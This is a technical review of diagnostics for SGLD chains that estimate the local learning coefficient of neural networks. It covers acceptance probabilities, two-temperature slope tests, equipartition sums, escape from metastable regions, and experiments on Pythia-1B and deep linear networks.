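The last term is the full gradient at w*, which the program computes once. The difference between the first two terms varies little from batch to batch while the chain stays close to w*, so most of the gradient noise disappears. Each step needs a second gradient, which roughly doubles the computation. The noise reduction shrinks as the chain moves away from w*. The proofs do not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

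### The acceptance probability

Some samplers remove step-size error completely by treating each step as a proposal. The program accepts the move from w to w′ with probability

min( 1, π(w′)·p(w′ → w) / [ π(w)·p(w → w′) ] )

and otherwise stays at w. Here π is the target density, and p is the probability density of proposing the move in the given direction. If the proposed steps are small enough to follow the target accurately, nearly all of them pass.

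Lau and colleagues compute this acceptance probability only as a warning of numerical error and never reject a step. They recommend a step size that gives an average of 0.9 to 0.95, and they suggest checking only about one step in twenty to save computation. Their preprint advises a larger step when the average is below this range and a smaller one when it is above, which is backwards. A low acceptance probability means the steps are too large, so ε needs to be smaller. The proposal formula also uses a different convention from their SGLD update, so ε in the proposal formula has to become ε/2.

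In a quadratic well, the logarithm of the ratio simplifies to

−(ε/8) · ( ‖∇U(w′)‖² − ‖∇U(w)‖² )

where U is the negative log of the target density, nβ·L_n(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖². With many directions and full gradients, an average acceptance of 0.95 corresponds to a sum of (εk)³ over all directions of about 0.3, and 0.9 to a sum of about 1.4. If 100 equally stiff directions produce nearly all of this sum, the recommended range allows the LLC to be 4 to 6 per cent too high. With 10,000 such directions, the error is only about 1 per cent, because the same acceptance probability then requires a smaller step.

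Because of the cube, soft directions have almost no effect on the acceptance probability. In the three-direction example, it is above 0.9999 from the first step, long before the chain has spread along the softer directions. A high acceptance probability is therefore evidence only about numerical error in the stiff directions.

The acceptance probability is also poor evidence about gradient noise. With 100 directions, εk = 0.02 and q = 0.72, as in the calculation above, the true LLC is 50, but the chain settles at about 86. The acceptance probability still averages more than 0.99 if the program computes it from full losses and gradients. It is even closer to 1 if the program uses the same mini-batch for the gradients and both losses, because each step follows that batch's own loss accurately. A researcher who followed the target range would then increase the step size, which would make the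 error worse.

Rejecting steps would correct the sampled distribution only if the program used the full dataset to decide which steps to reject. *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (2023) shows that a chain with a mini-batch acceptance step converges to a different distribution from the target.

### Looking for a range of step sizes that agree

Researchers can also repeat the LLC estimate at several step sizes ε and look for a range where it stays constant. At small ε, the estimate rises with ε because the chain gets closer to equilibrium in the same number of steps. At large ε, it rises because the stationary distribution becomes too wide. A correct estimate should lie in a flat range between the two.

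The table gives the expected LLC at step 4,000 for the three-direction example and for a version without the middle direction. Both use full gradients.

| Step size | Curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 | Curvatures 1 and 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.00005 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.0002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 0.005 | 1.03 | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.91 |
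| Correct value | 1.10 | 0.62 |

With all three directions, the estimate never levels off, which correctly shows that 4,000 steps are too few. With only two directions, the estimate is 17 per cent too low, but it looks reliable because it changes by only about 2 per cent between step sizes of 0.00005 and 0.001. A gap between the stiff and soft curvatures produces this false plateau in the step-size search, just as it produces a nearly flat loss trace.

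Halving ε and doubling the number of steps isolates the errors caused by the step size, because the chain still gets equally far toward equilibrium. A change in the estimate then comes from step-size error or gradient noise. When these errors are small, both are roughly proportional to ε, so doubling the second estimate and subtracting the first removes most of them. In the example with 100 noisy directions, the estimate falls from 86 to 68, and the extrapolation gives the correct 50. In the three-direction example, it would remove step-size error but not the shortfall from missing directions.

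Varying γ or nβ is a different kind of test, because both settings change the target distribution. A chain can sample its target perfectly and still reveal little about the network. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses settings chosen to avoid two such uninformative targets for its reinforcement-learning agent. If the penalty is weak and nβ is low, a large step size can leave the sampled policies performing about as badly as a generic one. If the penalty is strong and nβ is low, the chain stays so close to w* that noise dominates the difference in regret, which the paper uses in place of loss.

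### Energy histograms at two temperatures

Shirts (2012), in *Simple quantitative tests to validate sampling from thermodynamic ensembles*, devised a test for molecular simulations that requires no knowledge of the correct energy distribution. At inverse temperature β, the probability of energy E is proportional to Ω(E)·e^(−βE), where Ω(E) measures how many arrangements have that energy. Nobody can calculate Ω(E) for a realistic liquid, but it is the same at every temperature. Dividing the distributions from two simulations therefore cancels it:

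ln[ P₂(E)/P₁(E) ] = constant − (β₂ − β₁)·E

The logarithm of the ratio, plotted against energy, should be a straight line with a known slope. Shirts recommends dividing the shared energy range into perhaps 20 to 40 bins to check the line visually, and estimating the slope with a maximum-likelihood fit, which needs no bins. A slope that repeatedly differs from the correct one by more than two or three standard errors is evidence of a mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for Molecular Dynamics* (2018) later applied the method to simulated water with several thermostats, the algorithms that hold a simulation at its set temperature.

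The same cancellation works for weight chains. The researcher runs chains at two values of nβ, with the same γ and step size, and compares the distributions of the loss. The Gaussian penalty is identical in both, so it is part of the unknown factor that cancels. The correct slope is minus the difference between the two values of nβ, for any network. For an LLC of 100, raising nβ by 20 per cent moves the mean loss by less than two standard deviations, so the histograms overlap well.

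The losses must come from the full dataset or a very large fixed sample. Mini-batch noise widens both histograms without moving them further apart, which flattens the fitted line. If real changes in the loss make up only 0.9 per cent of the recorded variance, the fitted slope would be about 0.9 per cent of its correct value, even for a perfect sampler.

This test is very sensitive to errors that grow with nβ. In a stiff direction with εk = 0.15, step-size error makes the LLC about 4 per cent too high but the slope 7.5 per cent too shallow. In the example with 100 noisy directions, the slope between two nearby values of nβ is only 9 per cent of what it should be, because raising nβ also amplifies the gradient noise. This noise error does not show up in the acceptance probability.

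The slope test is poor at detecting missing directions. At step 4,000 in the three-direction example, the slope is 98.5 per cent of its correct value, but the LLC is less than half what it should be. This is because the stiff direction responds correctly to the change in temperature, while the others contribute little to the loss at either temperature. Shirts warns that the energies can be consistent with the target even if the simulation stays trapped in a small part of the space.

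### The mean loss and the variance of the loss

A related identity needs only one temperature. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, gives a short proof that when β changes, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the log-likelihood. Applied to the loss itself, this becomes

d(mean loss)/d(nβ) = −variance of the loss

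If the mean excess loss is λ/(nβ), differentiating gives a variance of λ/(nβ)², so one can estimate the LLC from the variance. Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 and, as Cai recounts, proved that it converges to the learning coefficient under the usual assumptions of the theory.

Comparing the two estimates is a useful test of the step size. If the chain is too wide by a factor f in every direction, the estimate from the mean is too large by a factor f and the estimate from the variance by f². Cai checked this on the loss u², where the true LLC is 0.5, with a deliberately large step. The exact stationary values are 0.556 from the mean and 0.617 from the variance, and the chains gave 0.555 and 0.631. In the example with 100 noisy directions, the estimates would clearly disagree, at 86 and 148.

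But the two estimates can agree when most of the LLC is missing. In the three-direction example, they are 0.528 and 0.499 at step 4,000, and 1.099 and 0.995 at equilibrium, so the relative gap is larger once the chain has converged. A direction that contributes c to the first estimate contributes 2c² to the second. These contributions are equal if the direction is stiff and fully relaxed (c = 1/2) or has not begun to spread (c = 0). They differ only for directions in between, and the penalty can keep a direction there permanently. Agreement therefore doesn't rule out missing directions, and a moderate gap does not prove that the chain has failed.

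Real networks produce larger gaps. For Cai's MNIST networks, the table compares the mean-based estimate, measured from the loss at the checkpoint, with the variance-based estimate, corrected for evaluation noise.

| Epoch | From the mean | From the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 228 |

At epoch 1 the mean-based and variance-based estimates have opposite signs, which a slope in the loss would cause. Neither estimate measures the LLC at a checkpoint with such a slope. On an exactly linear loss with gradient g, the mean-based estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ and the variance-based estimate is +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

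The gaps at epochs 40 and 100 are harder to interpret. A slope or too large a step would make the variance-based estimate larger than the other, but here it is smaller. Directions that contribute only partly could explain this. In a quadratic well, each accounts for a gap of at most 1/8, so the gap of 145 at epoch 100 would need at least 1,160 of them. The chains could also be short compared with their correlation time, which would make them underestimate the variance. The two estimates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

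### Kinetic and configurational temperature

Physicists also check whether a simulation has the temperature they set. Samplers that give each weight a momentum as well as a position allow a simple version of this check. It uses the kinetic temperature, which is the average kinetic energy per weight, scaled so that its expected value is the target temperature. The exact distribution of its random errors is known, so a researcher can tell whether a deviation is larger than chance would produce. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) uses kinetic temperature to assess samplers for neural networks.

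SGLD has no momentum, so its chains have to be checked with the other measure that Wenzel and colleagues describe, the configurational temperature. This is the average, over all the weights, of each weight times the gradient of the energy with respect to that weight. Its expected value under the target is again the temperature, but there is no known general formula for its random error. Both measures also work on any subset of the weights.

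*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) measured kinetic and configurational temperatures separately for every weight matrix and bias vector. The kinetic temperatures generally matched the target, while the configurational ones varied more and sometimes fell slightly below zero at low temperatures. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) reports each chain's kinetic temperature, a bias diagnostic, alongside R-hat, a convergence diagnostic. According to the paper, accuracy should worsen at low temperatures, where step-size error and gradient noise are larger relative to the intended randomness.

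For SGLD, a correct kinetic temperature would not be enough to show that the weights have equilibrated, because momenta can settle quickly while the weights are still spreading along soft directions. The configurational temperature can detect this because it depends on the weights' positions.

### The equipartition sum

For a weight chain, it makes sense to measure positions from w*. Take one direction, with displacement u. Because the derivative of e^(−U) is −(∂U/∂u)·e^(−U), integration by parts gives

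∫ u · (∂U/∂u) · e^(−U) du = ∫ e^(−U) du

The boundary term vanishes because the Gaussian penalty makes the density negligible far away. Dividing by the right-hand side shows that u·∂U/∂u averages exactly 1 at equilibrium. Adding up all d directions gives

mean of (w − w*)·∇U(w) = d

Physicists call this kind of result equipartition because every direction has the same share. It does not require the loss to be quadratic or w* to be a minimum.

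In a quadratic well, each direction's share, the fraction of its equilibrium variance that it has reached by step t, is about 1 − exp(−εkt). In the three-direction example at step 4,000, the shares are 0.998, 0.060 and 0.003. They add up to 1.06 instead of 3, which shows that two of the directions are far from equilibrium. Gradient noise, by contrast, pushes the shares above 1.

| Check | Three directions at step 4,000 | 100 directions with noisy gradients |
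|---|---|---|
| Error in the LLC | 52% too low | 72% too high |
| Acceptance probability | above 0.9999 | above 0.99 |
| Two-temperature slope, relative to the correct one | 0.985 | 0.09 |
| LLC from mean and from variance | 0.528 and 0.499 | 86 and 148 |
| Equipartition sum | 1.06 instead of 3 | 172 instead of 100 |

The sum takes little extra computation because the program already has the mini-batch gradient at each step. It only has to take the dot product of that gradient with the displacement from w* and add γ times the squared distance from w*. A fresh random batch gives the right answer on average. If the batches repeat in a fixed order, earlier steps have already moved the weights in response to the same batch, so a separate evaluation is safer.

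Unfortunately, the sum also counts directions that hardly affect the loss. In a quadratic well it equals

2 × (mean-based LLC estimate) + γ × (mean squared distance from w*)

These terms are 1.056 and 0.004 at step 4,000, and 2.198 and 0.802 at equilibrium. In a large network the second term, the penalty, dominates. For the 33-million-parameter language model with an estimated LLC of about 39, the first term would be only 78, so the penalty would have to make up nearly all of the required 33 million. With γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.00005, a perfectly flat direction contributes only 0.2 per cent of its equilibrium amount by step 4,000. The total would therefore be far too low even if every direction that matters for the LLC had equilibrated.

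A low total is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the LLC is wrong. A total close to d is good evidence that the chain has spread fully, unless directions that contribute more than 1 offset others that contribute less. Splitting the sum by layer makes this less likely. A strong penalty makes the test more practical. With the γ of 100 that Hoogland and colleagues used, even flat directions can relax within a chain of 200 steps, so a low total would be a real warning.

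With a weak penalty, testing particular directions is more informative. The middle direction of the example has a share of 0.06 at step 4,000. At equilibrium, the average share over eight chains would be that low by chance only about once in 10,000. Such directions are hard to find in a real network, because the standard methods for computing curvatures find the stiffest directions first.

The identity can also show how much the penalty itself lowers an estimate. For the loss u²v², Cai derives an equivalent relation between the LLC estimate and the spread along one arm of the cross:

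λ̂ = 1/2 − (γ/2) · (mean of u²)

The relation holds at equilibrium in the limit of small steps, with the penalty centred on the crossing point. At Cai's settings, a perfect sampler would give about 0.43 rather than 0.5. The penalty's finite width causes this gap, so neither a longer chain nor a smaller step would close it.

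## Whether a local equilibrium exists and the chain stays in it

The LLC describes the region around w*, so a chain has to settle in that region and stay there until the measurement ends. Physicists say a system is in metastable equilibrium when it has settled in one region but not yet escaped from it. A chain can reach this state only if it settles faster than it escapes. Experiments on a large language model give good reason to doubt that weight chains do.

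### Settling before escaping

A liquid that cools below its freezing point without crystallising is supercooled. The crystal would be more stable, but it has to grow from a small cluster that forms by chance. Until one forms, the liquid can settle into a state with steady properties. Cavagna (2009), in *Supercooled Liquids for Pedestrians*, describes a temperature, called the kinetic spinodal, below which the liquid cannot settle because crystals form faster than it relaxes. Any measurement made before the crystal forms is then of a liquid that has not settled.

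*Glass and polycrystal states in a lattice spin model* finds this limit in a Monte Carlo simulation. At one temperature, the equilibration and crystallisation times are both about 10,000 steps. Below that temperature, fast cooling leaves the energy above the liquid's equilibrium value, while slow cooling lets crystals form and takes the energy below it. Shorter simulations would not reveal the limit.

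A weight chain starts at low loss, so stopping it before it settles makes the LLC estimate too low. Running it until it escapes to a region of lower loss also makes the estimate too low. The correct value can therefore be higher than both an early estimate and a late one.

Molecules can also stay in one shape for a long time before switching to another. *A mathematical formalization of the parallel replica dynamics* (Le Bris, Lelièvre and colleagues, 2011) describes such states precisely for Langevin dynamics, the continuous-time process that SGLD approximates. If many random paths start in a region, the distribution of those that have not yet left converges to a fixed distribution, called the quasi-stationary distribution. Once it has converged, the chance of leaving per unit of time is constant, so exit times follow an exponential distribution. *Jump Markov models and transition state theory*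 (2016) calls a region metastable if this convergence is fast compared with the exit time.

Without barriers, the chain may escape before it converges. In a flat interval whose ends are open, the influence of the starting point fades only three times as fast as the paths escape. The paths that remain are also unrepresentative, because those near the ends tend to leave. The variance of their positions is 43 per cent smaller than that of a uniform distribution over the interval.

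For nine in ten chains to stay in the region for a full run of 20 relaxation times, the average escape time has to be about 190 relaxation times. Researchers could estimate both times by running many chains and recording when each one leaves. Parallel replica dynamics, a molecular simulation method, already does something similar. It typically runs 100 to 10,000 copies of a system in one region and restarts any copy that leaves while the copies are settling. *A Generalized Parallel Replica Dynamics* (2014) uses the Gelman–Rubin statistic, R-hat, to judge when they have settled.

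### What counts as leaving w*

Before measuring escape times, a researcher has to define the region the chain escapes from. Le Bris and colleagues suggest assigning each position to the minimum that noiseless descent reaches from there. This is awkward for neural networks because their minima often form connected sets, so descent from a displaced point would usually end somewhere other than w* even if the chain had crossed no barrier.

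Hitchcock and Hoogland define the LLC estimator on a bounded neighbourhood in which no point has a lower loss than w*, and no point with the same loss has a lower LLC. In practice they replace the boundary with the usual Gaussian penalty, which they acknowledge departs from the theory. If the penalty is too weak, the localized posterior extends into other regions, so a chain can equilibrate and still give the wrong LLC.

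A negative LLC estimate is the clearest symptom, since the true LLC cannot be negative. However, it is not proof that the chain crossed a barrier. Ji and colleagues work out the case where the minimum of a quadratic loss with curvature 1 lies at a distance b from w*. For a weak penalty, the estimate is about

½ − nβ·b²/2

The estimate becomes negative once b exceeds 1/√(nβ), or about 0.18 at nβ = 30. If training stopped slightly short of the minimum, a chain can therefore give a negative estimate even when it settles into the basin that contains w*.

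The other common symptom, a loss that grows without limit, is the numerical failure that too large a step causes.

### The dilemma over the penalty

Lau and colleagues suggest using a smaller step, a shorter chain or a larger γ when chains move to lower loss. A smaller step or a shorter chain makes it more likely that the chain stops before it has explored the region. A larger γ can overwhelm the gradient of the loss, so that the samples no longer depend on the loss landscape. For the worst cases, they recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps in a longer chain.

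The quadratic formula shows why γ is hard to choose. Keeping the weights close to w* in flat directions requires a large γ, but counting a direction of curvature h fully requires γ to be much smaller than nβh. If γ is much larger than nβh in every direction, the estimate is approximately

(nβ/2γ) × (sum of the curvatures)

This still measures how much the loss rises under small random changes to the weights. But it no longer counts constrained directions, and it is proportional to 1/γ.

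Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of one trained model while varying only γ and the step size, and the results differed by orders of magnitude. They advise keeping both settings constant when comparing estimates, and raising nβ before adding a penalty. Raising nβ confines the chain more tightly in directions where the loss rises but has no effect in flat directions.

Published values of γ span a very wide range. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses one of the largest to sample around Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about 9 billion parameters.

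| Chains | γ | Standard deviation in a flat direction, 1/√γ |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, small transformers | 0.01 | 10 |
| Ji and colleagues, one attention head | 0.012 | 9 |
| *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* | 1 | 1 |
| *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* | 1 to 5 | 0.45 to 1 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer language model | 100 | 0.1 |
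| *Patterning in Practice*, Gemma 2 9B | 50,000 | 0.0045 |

With a step size of 0.0000001, even a flat direction in the Gemma chains relaxes within about 200 steps. The drawback is that a direction contributes at least half its full amount only if nβh is 50,000 or more, which at nβ = 30 would require a curvature h of about 1,700.

### When Langevin steps diverge

Hitchcock and Hoogland review proofs that the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which is SGLD with full gradients, can fail to converge over an infinite run. Roberts and Tweedie found in 1996 that it fails to converge on certain polynomial landscapes with degenerate critical points. Mattingly and colleagues later gave examples that diverge at any step size. In 2011, Hutzenthaler and colleagues proved divergence whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

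Deep linear networks meet this last condition. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of such a network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two layers the gradient can grow as the cube of the distance. The Gaussian penalty does not help, because its pull grows only linearly and adds to any overshoot.

For example, with the loss w⁴, one step without noise or penalty multiplies w by 1 − 2ε·nβ·w². With the sampler settings used earlier (ε = 0.00005 and nβ = 30), this factor falls below −1 once w is more than about 26 from the minimum. A chain at w = 30 moves to −51, then to 347, then to about −125,000, and overflows within a few more steps. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, a chain run forever would eventually jump far enough from the minimum to diverge in this way.

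A real run would almost certainly never reach the unstable zone. The equilibrium standard deviation of w is about 0.25, so the zone begins roughly 100 standard deviations out, and each step adds noise of only about 0.007. The chain is effectively in a metastable state that lasts far longer than any experiment. Accurate local averages are therefore still possible, even though the theorems rule out a global guarantee.

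The chain can diverge more easily on the cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂², because its walls get steeper further along the arms. At the same settings, the step becomes unstable about 37 units from the centre, which is less than four standard deviations of the penalty when γ = 0.01. The chain would rarely drift that far along a single arm, but a large network may have many arms, and a short chain would end before reaching the unstable region. A larger γ keeps the chain away from this region, so it also protects against numerical failure here.

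### Chains around Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested the standard method on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket in nested strings. They estimated the LLC separately for each of the model's 144 components. Of these, 128 are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 16 are larger processing blocks called MLPs. They also sampled whole layers and the full model.

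Each component had two chains of 160 updates, and the reported estimate averaged all of them. Ji and colleagues later compared the two halves of the last 60 updates. The mean loss was higher in the second half in 90.5 per cent of 20,654 component runs, whereas settled chains would show a rise only about half the time.

Averaging only the last 60 updates instead of all of them hardly changed the order of the components (the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.994), but it made the estimates typically 1.89 times as large, among those above 0.1. This ratio would be close to 1 if the chains had settled early, about 1.6 if the loss had risen in a straight line from the start, and about 2.0 if it had risen as the square of the step number.

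The stable ranking is not evidence of equilibrium, because if every component's loss is still rising, components whose loss rises faster will rank higher in either window. Because the loss was still rising, Ji and colleagues call their results finite-horizon responses.

### How far the weights moved

In a separate test, Ji and colleagues measured how far chains travelled. They ran two chains in each of 24 conditions, sampling five components and the full model at four checkpoints. They first defined a region in which the model's predictions are nearly unchanged. Among other limits, the cross-entropy loss may change by at most 0.1 nats and no block of weights may move by more than half its typical size.

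Chains with the original settings moved the weights by a median of 4.76 times their typical size, and none of the 48 ended inside the region. Ji and colleagues then tried settings from the reference library, *DevInterp*, with γ = 100, two step sizes and two inverse temperatures, and again no chain ended inside the region.

| Step size | nβ | γ | Median movement, in typical weight sizes | Chains ending inside | Loss of the full model (1.38 at w*) |
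|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 to 0.000025 | 1.77 | 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| 0.00001 | 636 | 100 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| 0.0001 | 636 | 100 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| 0.00001 | 1,700 | 100 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.12 |
| 0.0001 | 1,700 | 100 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 7.24 |
| 0.0000001 | 1.77 | 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The loss of 10.56 in the first row is close to 10.83, the loss the model would have if it gave every token the same probability, so the chain had destroyed nearly everything the model had learned about the task. In the second and fourth rows the loss fell below its starting value because the stronger gradient term was in effect training the model further on the sampled batch. The LLC estimate was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions, depending on the settings. The full model and the MLPs diverged at the larger step size.

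Running the library's settings for longer would not bring the chains back. The movements in the table differ between the two step sizes by a factor of 2.32, which is what the formula for a flat direction predicts after 160 steps. By the same formula, the weights would eventually settle at about 7.7 times their typical size, further out than any of these chains got.

The chains also leave the region around the trained weights much sooner than they relax. Ji and colleagues calculate that γ must be about 700,000 to hold the movement to 5 per cent of a typical weight, which implies a typical weight of about 0.024. At the original step size for a head, noise alone moves such weights by half their size in about 6 steps, and only directions with a curvature above roughly 3,800 would relax that quickly. At the library's smaller step size and nβ = 636, the weights take about 15 steps to move that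 far, and directions with a curvature above 10 could relax in that time. In directions with lower curvature, the chain is still spreading when it leaves.

With γ near 700,000, the chain stays close to w*, but the loss gradient has a negligible effect at these settings, so the chain samples only the penalty.

The region may be too strict. At equilibrium, the excess loss should average λ/(nβ). For an LLC of 100 and nβ = 636, that is 0.16 nats, which exceeds the permitted change of 0.1. At the nβ of about 22 that Hoogland and colleagues used, it would be 4.5 nats. Leaving the region is therefore not always a sampling error, since some target distributions lie mostly outside it. The negative estimates are still a problem. An LLC measured at low nβ also may not describe the trained network at all.

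### A curve that follows the training loss

Escape can also make a plot of the estimate over training misleading. If the chain always ends at a badly damaged model, its average loss is nearly the same at every checkpoint. The estimate subtracts the loss at w* from that average, so it rises whenever the training loss falls.

Ji and colleagues found this pattern when they sampled the full model. Across all 154 checkpoints, the estimate correlated at about 0.99 with the negative of the checkpoint's own loss, on both versions of the bracket task. Assuming a constant average loss along the chain explained 86 per cent of the variation on one version and 92 per cent on the other. A researcher could easily mistake such a curve for growing complexity.

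The pattern was weaker later in training, and from step 2,000 on the constant-loss assumption explained only 18 and 49 per cent. Estimates for single components also tracked how well a simple probe could read the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket from the model, even after Ji and colleagues removed the trend over time. But changes in the estimates and in probe performance between neighbouring checkpoints, which matter most for locating when a structure forms, had a correlation of only 0.05.

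### Sampling one component with an acceptance step

Ji and colleagues instead sample one component at a time and reject some moves. They replace the ordinary loss with K, which measures how far the changed model's predictions are from the checkpoint's. K is zero at w* and never negative, so the estimate cannot be negative either.

Let u be the displacement, with each block of weights measured in units of its typical size. The sampler proposes

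u′ = √(1 − a²) · u + a · r · ξ

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and r is the width of the penalty, so γ = 1/r² in these units. It accepts the move with probability min(1, exp(−τ·(K(u′) − K(u)))), where τ takes the place of nβ. The proposal preserves the Gaussian penalty exactly, so the acceptance step only has to account for K. Every decision uses the whole fixed set of 128 sequences, which removes both step-size error and mini-batch noise.

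At the final checkpoint, they sampled each of the 144 components on both artificial bracket strings and natural text, for a total of 288 targets. They used r = 0.1 and τ = 1,000, with four chains of 256 burn-in steps and at least 512 retained draws. Each chain started from its own random draw from the penalty, which makes R-hat a far more meaningful check than when all chains start at w*. All 288 targets passed, with R-hat below 1.01 and effective sample sizes of at least 400.

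The chains passed partly because the target at these settings differs little from the penalty, which the sampler can draw from almost independently at each step. The resulting estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the sum of their curvatures did, with a correlation of 0.997. The chains had equilibrated, but the estimates reflected average steepness more than the number of constrained directions.

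A wider sweep covered seven components, six checkpoints, three widths and five values of τ up to a million. For each of the 630 combinations, Ji and colleagues sampled both the real K and its quadratic approximation, using proposals guided by the gradient. Both versions passed the checks on K in 405 combinations, but both passed the checks on every recorded quantity in only 329. In the other 76, K appeared settled when another quantity had not.

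Failures were concentrated at τ of 100,000 or more, where the stiffest directions force small steps and the others relax slowly. MLPs with the widest penalty also failed often, because their chains left the region. A narrow penalty keeps the chain local, but then K matters only when τ is very large, and at those values the range of curvatures makes sampling too slow.

Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the spectrum of curvatures directly and inserting it into the quadratic formula. The result grew by a factor of about four for each tenfold increase in τr² between 10,000 and a million, without levelling off. Even perfect local sampling would therefore give an LLC estimate that depends on τ and r throughout this range.

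### How far the Pythia result extends

The study covers one model and one artificial task, and its SGLD chains had only 160 to 210 updates. Its original nβ of 1.77 is unusually low, although the tests with the library's settings partly address that concern. On natural text, the correlation between the new LLC estimates and the effect of removing a component fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

The SGLD tests used plain SGLD, which adds the same amount of noise to every weight. Some other work on large models uses a preconditioned version, which adapts the step to each weight. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to estimate LLCs, and Ji and colleagues report that the work covers Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Preconditioning can reduce the noise in stiff directions, so those chains may move differently. The displacements measured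 in Pythia-1B therefore do not carry over directly, but they are a strong reason to measure displacement in the larger models too.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* also uses preconditioning, with 16 chains for one of its sets of models. It looks for settings that remain stable at every checkpoint and rejects those that produce large spikes or significant autocorrelation in the loss. These checks can catch numerical failure and some escapes, but not a set of chains that all drift away smoothly and level off at the same high loss.

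Ji and colleagues ran a control that can catch this, repeating each chain with identical noise but without the loss gradient. For the full model at the final checkpoint, the average loss was 11.59 without the gradient and 10.56 with it, so most of the rise came from noise alone. If the two versions of a chain travel equally far and reach similar losses, the landscape had little influence on where the chain went. The control takes one extra run, and researchers can also record the distance from w* relative to the size of the weights and the change in the model's predictions.

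## Testing samplers where the answer is known

The checks described so far compare a chain with itself, with other chains, or with identities that any correct sampler obeys. Physicists also test a sampler more directly by running it on a system with an exact solution. The classic choice is the two-dimensional Ising model, a square grid of magnetic spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Lars Onsager solved it in 1944 for an infinite grid. In units of the coupling strength, the model becomes magnetic below a temperature of about 2.27, and its average energy per spin at that temperature is exactly −√2. Bruria Kaufman extended the solution to finite grids in 1949, so physicists can compare it directly with a simulation.

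Equilibration is especially slow near the Ising model's critical temperature, because large patches of aligned spins take a long time to turn over. The model's exact solution can also expose errors that convergence checks miss. In 1992 Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong simulated a small Ising grid with an algorithm that flips whole clusters of spins. The runs settled and had small error bars, but the energies were wrong because a widely trusted random number generator produced subtly correlated numbers.

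### Deep linear networks

For weight chains, the closest counterpart to the Ising model is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another:

f(x) = W_N ⋯ W_2 W_1 x

The N layers of a deep linear network multiply together into a single matrix. Many different settings of the layers give the same product, so the loss has the kind of flat and degenerate directions that make real networks hard to sample.

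The network's task is to reproduce a target matrix B. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among all the weight settings that do this perfectly. If every layer has width d and B has rank r (the number of independent directions in its output), the formula simplifies to

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N) + a(N − a)/(4N)

where a is the remainder when d − r is divided by N.

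Take two layers of width 2 and a target of zero. The network has eight weights, and the formula gives 0 + 12/8 + 0, or 3/2. A direct calculation shows which settings have this LLC:

| Weights at w* | Independent quadratic directions | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ is the identity, W₂ is zero | 4 | 2 |
| W₁ keeps only the first coordinate, W₂ only the second | 3 | 3/2 |
| Both matrices are zero | 0 | 3/2 |

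All three networks compute the same function, but their LLCs differ. In the first row, any change to the four entries of W₂ changes the output, while changes to W₁ alone do not. Each of the four constrained directions contributes 1/2 to the LLC. In the last row, the loss has no quadratic terms, so the LLC has to come from the formula.

### Networks with up to 100 million parameters

Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on randomly generated deep linear networks, using the same sampler settings for every network of a given size. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, by Furman and Lau, presents the same experiments in more detail. The last column below, calculated from the step size and chain length, gives the distance that noise alone would move a weight by the end of the chain.

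| Parameters | Step size | Steps | Runs reported | Typical movement of a free weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0000005 | 10,000 | 99 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000005 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000001 | 50,000 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 1 million | 0.00000005 | 50,000 | 99 | 0.05 |
| 10 million | 0.00000002 | 50,000 | 93 | 0.03 |
| 100 million | 0.00000002 | 50,000 | 54 | 0.03 |

After a 90 per cent burn-in, the estimates closely matched the theoretical values at every network size. They remained accurate when the researchers first trained the networks with SGD and then sampled around the minimum it found. Some chains diverged, and the largest networks have fewer runs because of these failures and limited computing time.

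Both papers acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The researchers sampled at random optimal settings but compared the results with the minimum LLC over all optimal settings, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at any particular one. In the first row of the two-layer example, the true LLC is 2 and the minimum is 3/2, so an estimate that was 25 per cent too low would appear perfect. Lau and colleagues did not expect the LLC to vary much between optimal settings, but they were not certain.

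On a small ReLU network, Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with a sampler that uses full gradients and rejects inaccurate steps. The two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is good evidence that mini-batches and step-size error had little effect on SGLD's results there, but weaker evidence of equilibration. Both samplers started at the same weights and used the same step size, so chains of similar length would fall short of equilibrium by similar amounts.

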